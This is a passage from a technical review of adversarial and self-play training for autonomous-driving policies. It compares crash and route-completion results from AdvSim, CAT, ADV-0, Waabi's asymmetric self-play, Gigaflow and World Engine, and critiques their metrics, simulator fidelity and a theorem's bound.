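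How well each policy drove before adversarial training probably explains much of the disagreement. A policy that crashes in almost a fifth of ordinary scenes has not yet learned basic collision avoidance, and practice with dangerous traffic can improve its ordinary driving too. ARC's original policy had no collisions in ordinary driving, so adversarial training could only maintain or worsen that record. A company that retrains a mature driving system is closer to the second case, so the gains in Mei and colleagues' table are a poor guide to what it should expect.

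Crash rates and route completion do not reveal overcautious driving, such as braking for every car in the next lane, if the car still reaches its destination. Kuutti and colleagues noticed the 21-second gap because they measured following distance. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) treat the tension between safety and efficiency as a general problem of reinforcement learning for driving, with or without an adversary. They gave the policy a model that predicts future safety violations, which reduces the need to slow down when no violation is likely. This improved the balance between reward and safety on two datasets of recorded traffic.

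## Measured gains in simulation, and the comparison with self-play

Most studies of adversarial training report a crash rate and a route completion rate. The *crash rate* is the share of test scenarios in which the ego vehicle hits something. *Route completion* is the average share of its route that the ego vehicle covers. Some studies add a *cost*, which counts all safety violations, including leaving the road. Each of these metrics can mislead on its own. A policy that never sets off rarely crashes, but completes none of its route. A policy that steers off the road two seconds into an eight-second scenario can't hit anyone in the remaining six, so bad steering can lower the crash rate.

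The choice of test traffic matters just as much. The attacking cars in the CAT and ADV-0 tests follow fixed paths, so a policy that only learned to brake briefly whenever a car came near would escape many of them. That policy could still fail against a car that kept adjusting its course. Researchers therefore need to test a policy against attacks from methods it did not train on. A stricter test trains a new adversary against each finished policy, as Ma et al. and Kuutti et al. did.

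### Early results: AdvSim and CAT

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) retrained a driving system called P3, which predicts from lidar data which parts of the road will be occupied and then plans a path. Their scenes came from 5,000 recorded drives in North American cities. For each altered scene, they simulated what the car's lidar would measure, so P3 had to detect the attacking vehicle as well as avoid it.

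The search rejected any attack that would have hit the human driver's recorded path, so that path gave every training scene a collision-free solution without needing the expert driver that AlignADV uses. P3 could learn from the path by imitation.

| Training of P3 | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Standard, then difficult recorded scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
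| Standard, then AdvSim's scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Retraining with AdvSim nearly halved collisions in altered scenes, but training on difficult recordings, without an adversary, achieved about three quarters of that improvement. In the original scenes, training on the recordings did slightly better than AdvSim, though the difference was only about one of the 409 test scenes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the retrained P3 on scenes that AdvSim had generated against three other driving systems. The collision rate fell from 14.0 to 11.6 per cent, from 13.1 to 10.8 and from 6.8 to 5.3. These are relative reductions of 17 to 22 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in the scenes generated against P3 itself. Part of that gap arises because the P3 scenes were selected for the old P3's failures, so almost any change to the planner would have reduced collisions there. The smaller reductions are therefore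 the better estimate of what P3 learned.

The test was also open-loop. P3 planned a five-second path from one second of data and could not revise it, and the other vehicles did not react to P3. The result therefore measures how well P3 plans a single path, but doesn't show whether it can recover from a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAT in closed loop two years later. They trained policies from scratch on 400 Waymo recordings and tested them on 100 others, first with the recordings unaltered and then with CAT attacking each policy.

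| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, attacked | Route completed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 19.89% | 72.91% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
| Hand-written attacks | 15.61% | 62.42% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.15% | 68.89% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
| CAT, updated during training | 13.43% | 72.47% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

Compared with log replay, CAT prevented crashes in six or seven of the 100 ordinary scenes and about 15 of the attacked ones, with almost no loss of route completion in ordinary traffic. The hand-written attacks came close to CAT's crash rate under attack, but those policies covered ten percentage points less of their routes in ordinary traffic, which Zhang and colleagues put down to overcautious driving. The attacks prepared in advance show the value of updating the adversary, since CAT's crash rates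 were 3.7 and 8.8 points lower. (Route completion under attack is identical for log replay and the prepared attacks, down to the standard deviation, which looks like a copying error.)

The 15-point gain under attack was measured with the same method that generated the training traffic. ADV-0 later repeated the comparison with the same learning algorithm, TD3. Policies trained with CAT outperformed those trained on log replay by 11.2 points against CAT's own attacks, but by only 4.0 against those of SAGE, the method with adjustable attack strength. Some of CAT's benefit therefore carried over to a different attack method, though much less than the original test suggested.

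Liu and colleagues then used Adv-BMT, which works backwards from a chosen collision, to add crashes to Waymo recordings. They report that training a policy on these augmented recordings lowered its collision rate by 20 per cent compared with previous work. If that reduction is relative, it would lower CAT's rate from 13.43 per cent to 10.7, or by less than three percentage points. The comparison also measures the benefit of Adv-BMT over earlier methods of generating crashes, not the benefit of adversarial training as a whole.

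More varied attacks are a plausible reason for the gain. Liu and colleagues generated six attacks per scene with each method and measured their variety in two ways. CAT's attacks scored zero on both measures, while Adv-BMT's differed clearly from one another on one. The test may overstate CAT's lack of variety in training, where its attack on a scene changes as the policy changes.

### ADV-0's cross-test

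*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* contains a much broader test. The researchers trained 150 policies, using five kinds of traffic, six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random starting points for each combination. They then tested the policies in five traffic environments: the unaltered recordings and attacks by ADV-0, CAT, SAGE and the rule-based interceptor.

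Each column below is a way of training, each row is a test environment, and each figure is the average crash rate over the six algorithms.

| Test traffic | ADV-0 | ADV-0, traffic model not tuned | CAT | Interceptor | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered replay | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 28.9% | 31.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 37.4% |
| CAT's attacks | 27.1% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 36.8% |
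| SAGE's attacks | 26.3% | 27.0% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Interceptor's attacks | 21.7% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% |
| **Average** | **24.0%** | **25.8%** | **27.9%** | **28.7%** | **32.0%** |

ADV-0's policies crashed least in every row. On average they had a quarter fewer crashes than policies trained on log replay, and in unaltered traffic they had 24 per cent fewer. They also completed more of their routes, 71.0 per cent on average compared with 67.6 for CAT and 64.4 for log replay, so they did not avoid crashes simply by covering less of the route.

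No policy was trained against SAGE, so that row is the fairest test of whether the gains carry over to a new attacker. Against SAGE, ADV-0's policies had a crash rate 7.6 percentage points lower than policies trained on log replay. The difference was 8.5 points against ADV-0's own attacks, so familiarity with the attacker explains little of the gain. However, the attackers are similar, since each redirects one car in a Waymo recording and none involves a pedestrian, a cyclist or two cars acting together.

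The averages give little support to the paper's claim that policies trained by the other methods often do well against their own attacks and get worse against unfamiliar ones. Policies trained against the interceptor crashed more often against it than CAT's policies did, and when CAT attacked, CAT's policies did no better than the interceptor's. Policies trained by the other methods seem to have learned less overall, rather than learning too narrowly.

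The table's row for ADV-0's attacks uses the traffic model before tuning and omits the tuned version, which is harsher. Against the tuned version, the average return of ADV-0's policies fell from 44.6 to 43.5 and their cost rose from 0.598 to 0.615. Policies trained without tuning had a return of only 39.0.

#### Where the gain comes from

Without tuning the traffic model, ADV-0 achieved 6.2 points of the eight-point reduction in the average crash rate just by choosing among the original model's predictions according to the policy's estimated return.

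The crash rate also depends on what the adversary tries to reduce. When the researchers tuned the traffic model with collisions as the only measure of harm, the average crash rate was 27.0 per cent, compared with 24.0 for the normal method and 27.9 for CAT. Looking for other failures too therefore helped the policies avoid collisions, perhaps because the ego vehicle also learns to control a difficult situation when another car forces it off its line. Replacing the quick estimate of the return with full simulations lowered the normal method's rate only slightly, to 23.7 per cent.

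Results vary widely around the average, depending on the learning algorithm. PPO and GRPO discard each batch of drives after use, while SAC and TD3 store and reuse drives. The versions marked "Lag" add an explicit limit on safety violations.

| Learning algorithm | ADV-0, all five tests | CAT, all five tests | Log replay, all five tests | ADV-0, unaltered replay | CAT, unaltered replay | Log replay, unaltered replay |
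|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.5% | 27.1% | 27.8% | 17.7% | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| PPO | 24.8% | 28.8% | 35.4% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 22.9% |
| PPO-Lag | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.3% | 14.2% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| SAC | 22.5% | 28.0% | 31.6% | 13.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| SAC-Lag | 23.9% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 12.7% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| TD3 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 21.0% |

ADV-0's overall advantage over log replay ranges from 4.3 points with GRPO to 10.6 with PPO. In unaltered traffic, GRPO gained almost nothing, and CAT's policies crashed less often than ADV-0's when both were trained with TD3. The standard deviations in the TD3 comparison are about three points for each method, so the difference may be due to chance. The overall result is convincing because it holds for all six algorithms, but a team that uses only one of them has much weaker grounds for expecting a particular gain.

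Every method in the test trains for a million steps, which takes 4.0 hours with CAT and 5.9 with ADV-0. CAT could have trained for almost 1.5 million steps in the time ADV-0 needed. The paper does not compare the two at equal computing time, where ADV-0's 3.9-point lead could be smaller.

### The crashes that remain

Even the best average in unaltered traffic, 15.9 per cent, means a crash in about one scene out of six. The recordings last nine seconds, so this is roughly one crash per minute of driving. No company could put such a policy on a road, and these rates say nothing about the crash risk of any car in service. They belong to a research simulator, and several of its features push them up:

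- The researchers selected 500 recordings with complex interactions, so the test leaves out most uneventful driving.
- In unaltered replay, other cars may drive into an ego vehicle that is merely slower than the recorded driver.
- The policy detects its surroundings with 30 simulated laser beams that reach 50 metres. If the beams spread evenly around the car, neighbouring beams are more than ten metres apart at that distance, and a whole car fits between them.
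- At ten steps per second, a million training steps are only about 28 hours of driving.

The crash rate also leaves out many failures. In unaltered replay, ADV-0's policies had an average cost of 0.480. If each crash adds one to the cost, other violations, mainly leaving the road, were about twice as common as crashes. Adversarial training reduced these too, since policies trained on log replay averaged 0.588, but ADV-0's policies still struggled with basic steering.

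Differences between methods in the same simulator are more informative than the rates themselves, but they do not transfer between studies. CAT's policies crashed in 13.43 per cent of ordinary scenes in Zhang and colleagues' test, 15.95 per cent in Mei and colleagues' and 18.3 per cent in ADV-0's average across six algorithms. A new method with a crash rate of 15 per cent could therefore look better or worse than CAT, depending on which paper's figure was used.

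### Fine-tuning two existing planners

The policies in the cross-test were trained from scratch. To see whether adversarial training helps a system that can already drive, the researchers applied ADV-0 to two planners that had learned from recorded human driving. PlanTF proposes several paths and scores them, while SMART builds a path one piece at a time. Both output a path for a separate controller to follow, whereas the policies in the cross-test control the steering and pedals directly.

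| Planner | Crashes, all five tests | Crashes, unaltered replay | Crashes, SAGE's attacks | Route completed, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, original | 35.7% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 62.8% |
| PlanTF, fine-tuned | 26.3% | 19.9% | 30.5% | 67.4% |
| SMART, original | 39.6% | 25.5% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| SMART, fine-tuned | 30.5% | 23.0% | 35.2% | 63.1% |

Both planners' crash rates fell by about nine points on average, and the improvement was just as large against SAGE, which was not used in the fine-tuning. In unaltered traffic the planners gained only two to two and a half points, about the size of the variation between runs. The fine-tuned planners also kept less closely to the target speed, which the researchers interpret as choosing speed more conservatively in exchange for safety.

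It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the adversary. Planners that learn by imitation often fail once they drift away from the situations in their recordings, and any closed-loop practice could help them recover. The comparison covers only each planner before and after fine-tuning. A third version, fine-tuned for just as long on unaltered traffic, would have separated the effect of the attacks from that of the practice.

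Even after fine-tuning, both planners crashed more often than the policies that ADV-0 trained from scratch. The researchers attribute this partly to the same drift and partly to delay, because a planner follows its current path until it makes a new one.

### Rare scenes from real recordings

An adversary's inventions may differ from the dangers that occur on real roads. The researchers therefore searched the Waymo recordings for naturally rare scenes and tested the policies on those, without any further training. They used four criteria:

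- The time to collision dropped below 0.4 seconds.
- One road user reached a spot less than a second after another had left it.
- A vehicle braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or changed its acceleration very abruptly.
- The vehicles moved in an unusual pattern.

The results below are averages over the four groups, and the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The last column shows how much of the time the ego vehicle would have had to brake harder than 6 metres per second squared to avoid a collision.

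| Training | Shortest time to collision | Near misses | Time in need of emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.99 s | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| CAT | 0.83 s | 83.0% | 44.8% |
| Interceptor | 0.86 s | 74.5% | 48.8% |
| Log replay | 0.59 s | 89.5% | 69.7% |

ADV-0's policies kept larger safety margins and drove more smoothly. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements instead of reacting, ADV-0's policies still had the fewest near misses, although the interceptor's policies had a slightly longer average time to collision. Since no adversary designed these scenes, the result suggests that ADV-0's policies learned to leave more room in general.

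But near misses are a poor measure without a crash rate, because a policy that turns a near miss into a collision lowers its near-miss rate. The results for these scenes do not include collisions. The other two measures do not have this flaw, and they also favour ADV-0. The groups are small, too, at 3.2 to 7.4 per cent of the scenes, which would be 16 to 37 scenes if the percentages refer to the 500 selected recordings.

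The paper presents this as a test on real-world events. The scenes began on real roads, but the driving took place in the same simulator as the training, with the same simplified vehicle and 30 laser beams. The test therefore addresses whether the adversary's scenes resemble real danger, but not whether a simulated car resembles a real one. A policy that needs emergency braking a third of the time is also still far from safe.

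### A teacher that must solve its own scenes

All of these methods give the adversary a reward for the policy's failure. In *self-play*, copies or variants of the policy drive among one another instead, and the danger arises from their encounters. (The fictitious self-play that Ma and colleagues used is a different method.)

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) at the automated-lorry company Waabi combined the two ideas in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision. One policy, the teacher, learns to generate realistic scenarios that it can solve but a second policy, the student, cannot. The student learns to drive through these scenarios.

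In the motorway cut-in example, the teacher would therefore choose the 12-metre gap if it could brake in time itself but the student still reacted too slowly. This is close to the regret-based method PAIRED, except that the teacher also acts as the antagonist and has to demonstrate the solution. It has the same weakness, because a teacher that never learns to swerve cannot set scenes that require swerving.

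The Waabi team first used the method to train simulated road users, which then had significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and rare scenarios. The team then used the resulting policies to generate training scenes for a complete driving system that runs on sensor data. That system did significantly better than versions trained on scenes from leading adversarial methods or on real data alone.

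This comparison is more direct evidence about the value of an attacker than any contest between separately built driving systems, because it varies the training scenes. It suggests that an attacker that only looks for failures wastes part of the training. The teacher's scenes differ from the adversarial ones both in being solvable and in how the traffic behaves, and the comparison does not show which feature made the difference. It is also not an argument against having an opponent, because the teacher still looks for the student's weaknesses.

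### Self-play without an attacker

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, removed the attacker in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their policy learned entirely by driving among copies of itself, without recordings of human drivers. Training varies the weights in the copies' reward formulas, which produces both patient and pushy drivers, but none is rewarded for causing a crash.

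The team's simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight GPUs. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, which is about 7,300 years of driving at an assumed average of 25 kilometres per hour. The computer would simulate that much driving in about a week.

A danger that occurs once in 2,500 hours of driving would come up about 25,000 times in 7,300 years, but there is only roughly a one-in-ninety chance of encountering it in the 28 hours of an ADV-0 training run. Self-play also produces plenty of danger early on, when all the copies of the policy drive badly. As they improve, crashes become rarer and the policy learns less from each hour, but an extremely fast simulator can compensate by running more hours.

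The policy outperformed the best earlier results on three public benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan (based on recorded city driving), and Waymo's recordings in Waymax. This is the more persuasive part of the evidence, because other groups made the benchmarks and two of them contain recorded human traffic that the policy had never seen. The results on human traffic make it less likely that the policy's copies, which trained only with each other, developed habits that work only among themselves, such as relying on everyone to brake equally late.

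In simulation, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. Copies of the same policy drove the other vehicles, and all were rewarded for avoiding collisions. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the policy would crash if another driver were drunk or asleep, or if a new adversary were trained to defeat it.

### Whether training needs an attacker

The two experiments differ in almost everything, including the training method, so the gap between one incident in 17.5 years and one crash per minute doesn't show that adversarial training is hopeless.

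| | ADV-0 | Self-play in Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in training | About 28 hours | About 7,300 years, at 25 km/h |
| Hardware and time | Two GPUs, 5.9 hours | Eight GPUs, about a week at the same speed |
| Training traffic | 400 to 500 recordings, with one attacking car | Copies of the policy |
| Traffic behind the headline figure | Recordings selected for complex interactions | Copies of the policy |
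| Headline figure | A crash in 15.9% of unaltered scenes | One incident in 17.5 years |

By this estimate, self-play used about 120 times as much GPU time but produced more than two million times as much driving. Most of the difference therefore comes from the simulator's speed, which an adversarial method could in principle use too. ADV-0's adversary would require a lot of computation at that speed, because it runs a traffic model to propose 32 paths for each scene, whereas self-play needs only more copies of a policy that is already running.

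Comparing AdvSim with the later methods is also unfair because P3's collision rates describe single plans rather than closed-loop driving. Only comparisons within one study, such as ADV-0's cross-test and Waabi's comparison of training scenes, hold enough constant for us to learn much about the training method.

Self-play nevertheless shows that a policy can become very robust in simulation without an explicit attacker, if the simulator is fast enough and the other drivers vary enough. An attacker is most useful when simulation is slow, as it is with realistic camera images or lidar, and a team can simulate only hours or days of driving. An attacker is also hard to replace with self-play when a policy should cope with drivers who run red lights at full speed or ram other cars, because drivers rewarded for avoiding crashes have little reason to do either.

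A fair experiment would start with a policy trained by self-play, then train one copy with more self-play and another against an attacker limited to resolvable scenes. Both copies would get the same simulator and computing time, and both would then be tested against newly trained adversaries and in ordinary human traffic. If the copy trained only by self-play did just as well, the attacker would have been unnecessary.

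## From the simulator to real roads

Researchers measured all of these gains in simulators, except in the Michigan test-track experiment. The gains carry over to real roads only as far as the simulator accurately reproduces what the sensors detect, how the vehicle moves and how other people react.

Adversarial training can make such errors matter more. An adversary earns its reward when the policy fails, whether the cause is bad driving or a fault in the simulator. If simulated cars can drive through a kerb at some junction, an adversary may learn to attack through it, and the policy practises against a danger that doesn't exist. The policy can also exploit errors by learning manoeuvres that work only in simulation. Studies of driving describe many simulator errors but seldom show a policy or an adversary exploiting one, and the best evidence concerns simulated road users.

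### What the sensors see

A policy that drives from camera images needs pictures that change as the car moves. One way to produce them is *3D Gaussian splatting*, which rebuilds a recorded street as a cloud of small, translucent blobs with soft edges. Each blob has a position, an orientation, a size, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. An optimiser adjusts all of these until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the real photographs. To render a new picture, the computer projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that cover each pixel, from front to back:

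$$c=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, the front blob supplies 60 per cent of the colour and the next one 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. The rest comes from whatever lies behind them.

*World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, presents a training system built on this technique. The system reconstructs vehicles separately from the street, so it can move or remove a car and render what the ego vehicle's cameras would have seen.

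The rendered images are good near the recorded route. Further away, the optimiser had no photographs to match, so blobs that look right from one lane may smear or leave gaps when seen from the next. Li and colleagues warn that these flaws may affect what the policy learns. The risk is greater in adversarial training because attacks push the ego vehicle off its recorded route. A policy could plausibly learn to brake whenever the image degrades in this way, which would not happen with a real camera, though Li and colleagues did not observe this failure.

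A *generative world model* is a neural network that predicts what the sensors will record next from their recordings so far and the car's actions, without keeping a reconstruction of the street. It can produce scenes that nobody has recorded, and the ego vehicle does not have to stay near a recorded route. However, nothing guarantees that a parked van keeps its shape or stays where it was. An adversary rewarded for failures would benefit from such errors, for example a lorry that appears out of nowhere.

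Realistic images also make training slow. In one test of *World Engine*'s simulator, eight GPUs took 25.5 minutes to run 576 four-second scenes, about 1.5 times as fast as real time. Gigaflow, the self-play simulator without images, simulates driving more than 200,000 times faster than *World Engine* on the same number of GPUs. Running the policy's large image-processing network took 78 per cent of each step in *World Engine*, while rendering took only about 15 per cent.

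### How the vehicle moves

Training simulators usually simplify the car. The one in *World Engine* uses a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as two wheels in line that always roll in the direction they point. With speed $v$, front wheels turned by an angle $\delta$ and a distance $L$ between the axles, the sideways acceleration is

$$a_{\text{side}}=\frac{v^2\tan\delta}{L}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with the wheels turned by 10 degrees and the axles 3 metres apart, this gives a lateral acceleration of 23.5 metres per second squared. Tyres on a dry road can provide roughly 8 to 10, so a real car would slide in a turn that the simulated car completes.

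A policy could exploit this by dodging a sharp cut-in with a swerve that no real car can make. The adversary would then get no reward for the cut-in and try something else, so training would stop exposing a weakness that the policy still has on real roads. *World Engine*'s reward discourages such swerves only mildly, since breaking the comfort limits removes at most a sixth of a step's reward, while a collision with another road user removes all of it. But the policy picks its path from a fixed list, which prevents impossible swerves if every path on the list is drivable.

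For example, the steering of Ma and colleagues' test car responded more slowly than it did in the simulator. At 20 metres per second, a car with an extra delay of 0.2 seconds travels 4 metres further before it starts to turn. Engineers can measure steering and braking on an empty test track, so this part of the gap should be the easiest to reduce.

### How people react

The third part of the gap, how other road users react to the automated car, is the hardest to measure because nobody can replay a real encounter to see what the other driver would have done if the car had braked earlier. It is also the part with the best evidence of exploitation, because the Waymax paper reports that reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated road users.

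Drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model hardly ever run into the car in front, so a policy trained among them can brake abruptly or merge into a small gap and rarely be hit from behind. The reward in *World Engine* further weakens the incentive to avoid such manoeuvres, because it penalises only collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault, which excludes being hit from behind. This rule is sensible when the other cars are recorded and cannot react, but it lets the policy brake harder than a real driver behind it could handle.

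The attacking cars in CAT and ADV-0 follow fixed paths and never give way, whereas many real drivers who cut in by mistake would pull back when they noticed. A policy trained against these attackers may yield too often. Pedestrians and cyclists are even harder to imitate, and Li and colleagues list them among the road users whose interactions their traffic model does not yet capture well.

### What ADV-0's theorem guarantees

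*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a theorem that links ADV-0's training to real roads. It gives a lower bound on the policy's expected return in real traffic, $\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}$:

$$J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi)-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(G_\psi\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})\right]}.$$

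The first term on the right is the return against the adversary. The second is a penalty that grows as the adversary's traffic model $G_\psi$ departs from the original model $G_{\text{ref}}$, which is the traffic prior. $V_{\max}$ is the largest return the policy could collect from any situation.

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, $V_{\max}$ is 50 and the divergence is 0.01. The fraction is then about 7,000 and the square root is 0.1, so the penalty is about 700. ADV-0's policies had an average return of 44.6 against its attacks, so the theorem guarantees a real return of at least −655. This guarantee adds nothing, because the proof already assumes that no return is below $-V_{\max}$, which is −50 here.

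More realistic inputs mostly make the result worse. In the earlier motorway example with three possible paths, the adversary at a temperature of 10 had a divergence of 0.62 from ordinary traffic, which would raise the penalty to about 5,500. The proof also defines $V_{\max}$ as the largest reward in one step divided by $1-\gamma$. If a single step can gain or lose 10 points, $V_{\max}$ is 1,000, and even a divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 14,000. Counting only the 80 steps of an eight-second scene would reduce the original penalty of 700 only to about 390. To guarantee a return of 40 with the original figures, the divergence would have to be below about 0.0000004, which would make the adversary almost indistinguishable from ordinary traffic.

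A companion theorem gives an upper limit on the expected cost of safety violations and has the same problem. If the cost of each step is at most one point, a divergence of 0.01 adds 1,400 to the limit, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

#### How real traffic enters the proof

The main problem, which a tighter formula would not solve, is that the proof never measures how far the adversary is from real traffic. The appendix assumes that the original traffic model, trained on Waymo's recordings, closely approximates real traffic, and then uses the model in its place. The penalty therefore omits any difference between the two. With the same discount and $V_{\max}$, including that difference would add 99 points for every percentage point of probability that the traffic model assigns to the wrong movements.

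The proof also uses the same simulator for real and adversarial traffic. Once the other car's path is known, the simulator's rules determine the next state. This assumes that the simulated sensors and vehicle motion are perfect, so the theorem covers only the behaviour of other road users. Even for that behaviour, the model generates the other car's path from the initial situation and does not account for that driver reacting to the ego vehicle.

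According to the paper, "real traffic" in the theorem can also mean only the rare dangerous events. The substitution is least convincing in this case, because if such events make up 1 per cent of what the traffic model generates, traffic consisting only of them has almost nothing in common with the model's usual output. The appendix calls the assumption strong and restricts the guarantee to events that are plausible under the traffic model.

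The penalty disappears when the adversary's behavior matches the traffic prior. The theorem therefore gives its best guarantee for a policy's return in ordinary simulated traffic, with no attack. It provides no reason to prefer adversarial training, so the argument for ADV-0 must depend on its experiments.

### How World Engine retrains a policy

*World Engine* starts with a policy that has learned to drive by imitating recordings. A simple simulator checks the policy's planned path in each recorded scene, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Scenes in which the policy would hit something or leave the road are used for further training. In nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving, Li and colleagues found 5,340 such scenes among roughly 50,000.

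The system rebuilds these scenes by Gaussian splatting and generates new traffic for them. For this it uses what the paper calls a behaviour world model, which produces movements, not images. It varies each scene in one of two ways:

- A "scenario copy" shifts the destinations of the nearby road users and the ego vehicle by up to a metre, then generates new movements towards them.
- An "intent attack" picks a car at random from those nearest the ego vehicle, for example the nearest three, and gives it a destination within a metre or two of the ego vehicle's own.

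A filter rejects scenes in which vehicles leave the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start. Unlike AlignADV's expert, it does not test whether a driver could survive the rest of the scene.

The policy then trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is the sum of up to 5 points for progress, 5 for staying more than a second from a predicted collision and 2 for comfort, divided by 12. An at-fault collision with another road user, or leaving the road, makes the reward for that step zero. If the policy avoids a cut-in by braking hard, makes 60 per cent of the possible progress and breaks the comfort limits, it receives (3 + 5 + 0) / 12, or 0.67. A car standing still out of danger receives 0.58, which leaves a noticeable incentive to be cautious.

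To preserve ordinary driving skills, the training mixes in recorded driving and penalises departures from the original policy, much like the distillation in ARC. It prioritises moments when the current policy fails or nearly fails.

#### How its attacks differ from a learning adversary

In an intent attack, the attacking car is chosen at random from the neighbours and its destination follows a fixed rule, so the attack does not depend on how the policy drives. The policy's weaknesses determine which recorded scenes enter training and which moments get the most attention, but no adversary learns to make the attacks more effective as the policy improves.

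*World Engine* also completes the cycle only once. When Li and colleagues looked for new failures and repeated the training, their nuPlan policy tended to become unstable. They suspect that its 58.3-million-parameter network was too small to learn the corrections without losing some of what it had already learned. This resembles the forgetting that can occur in alternating training, although *World Engine* has no adversary that learns.

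Fixed attacks helped in *World Engine*, whereas in ADV-0's experiments, training against a frozen adversary was worse than training without one. The results may differ because *World Engine* started with a policy that could already drive and kept it close to its original behaviour, while the policies in that ADV-0 comparison learned from scratch. Neither study tested this explanation.

#### Results on nuPlan

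The main test used 288 scenes from recordings held out of training, chosen because ordinary policies tend to fail in them. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The progress score compared the vehicle's distance with the human driver's, and the overall score combined safety, progress and comfort.

| Further training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
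|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Common recorded scenes | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Closed-loop practice, no behaviour model | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full *World Engine* | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The full method reduced failures from 26 to 11 per cent, or by about 44 of the 288 scenes. Further training on common scenes did not reduce failures, even though the test consists of scenes where policies tend to fail and almost any change might have been expected to help. The choice of training scenes therefore mattered.

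Synthetic replays were nearly as good for avoiding failures, but the policy made 30 per cent less progress than before. Crash rates alone would not reveal this overcautious driving. The behaviour model's generated traffic also made the policy more careful, raising the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with closed-loop practice alone but lowering progress by 9 points. The final policy still made slightly more progress than the original one.

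Li and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need about ten times as much recorded data to achieve the same closed-loop improvement, while their project page gives a figure of 14 times. Both figures are extrapolations, because their largest training set was only about twice the size of the original policy's. *World Engine* did beat the policy trained on twice the data, and that result is more reliable because it was measured.

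#### Simulated results at Huawei

The team then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which is used in more than a million vehicles. The original policy had learned from about 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. The team trained it further on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. This took another 15,000 processor-hours, more than a third of the 40,000 used for the original training.

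The policy ran on the vehicle's own computer, which received simulated sensor data. This made the processing delays realistic, but not the images or the behaviour of the tyres and other drivers.

| Simulated test | Cases | Event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | 24.1% |
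| Cut-ins | 643 | Collisions | 45.5% |
| Cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | 13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | 13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with stationary objects | 20.0% |

The team's headline result, a 45.5 per cent reduction in collisions, is the largest of six reductions and applies only to cut-ins. The size of each percentage also matters less than the number of collisions it is based on. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both reductions of 45.5 per cent, but the first could easily be due to chance.

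Still, all six measures improved, including those for common driving. A mature system gained from the extra training without losing ordinary driving skill, as ARC's policies sometimes did. The largest improvement was in handling cut-ins, which the intent attacks are designed to produce. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whom the traffic model is known to imitate poorly, fell much less.

#### The road test in Shanghai

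Finally, the team drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai in an AITO M9, a production car, with very little other software between the policy and the controls. Two daytime runs covered a 65-kilometre route on urban motorways and elevated roads, and a night run covered about 70 kilometres of city and residential streets.

The retrained policy completed all three runs without a safety intervention. The original policy needed one when another car began to merge into its lane. It failed to respond and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the retrained policy detected the cut-in early and adjusted its speed smoothly.

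This test shows that a policy retrained on generated attacks can drive a real car through a busy city without obvious harm to its ordinary driving. *World Engine* claims too much in presenting it as a demonstration that the gains transfer to real vehicles. The two policies did not face the same cut-in, one intervention against none is a very small difference, and 200 kilometres is far too short to measure a crash rate.

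### What Waymo and Baidu disclose

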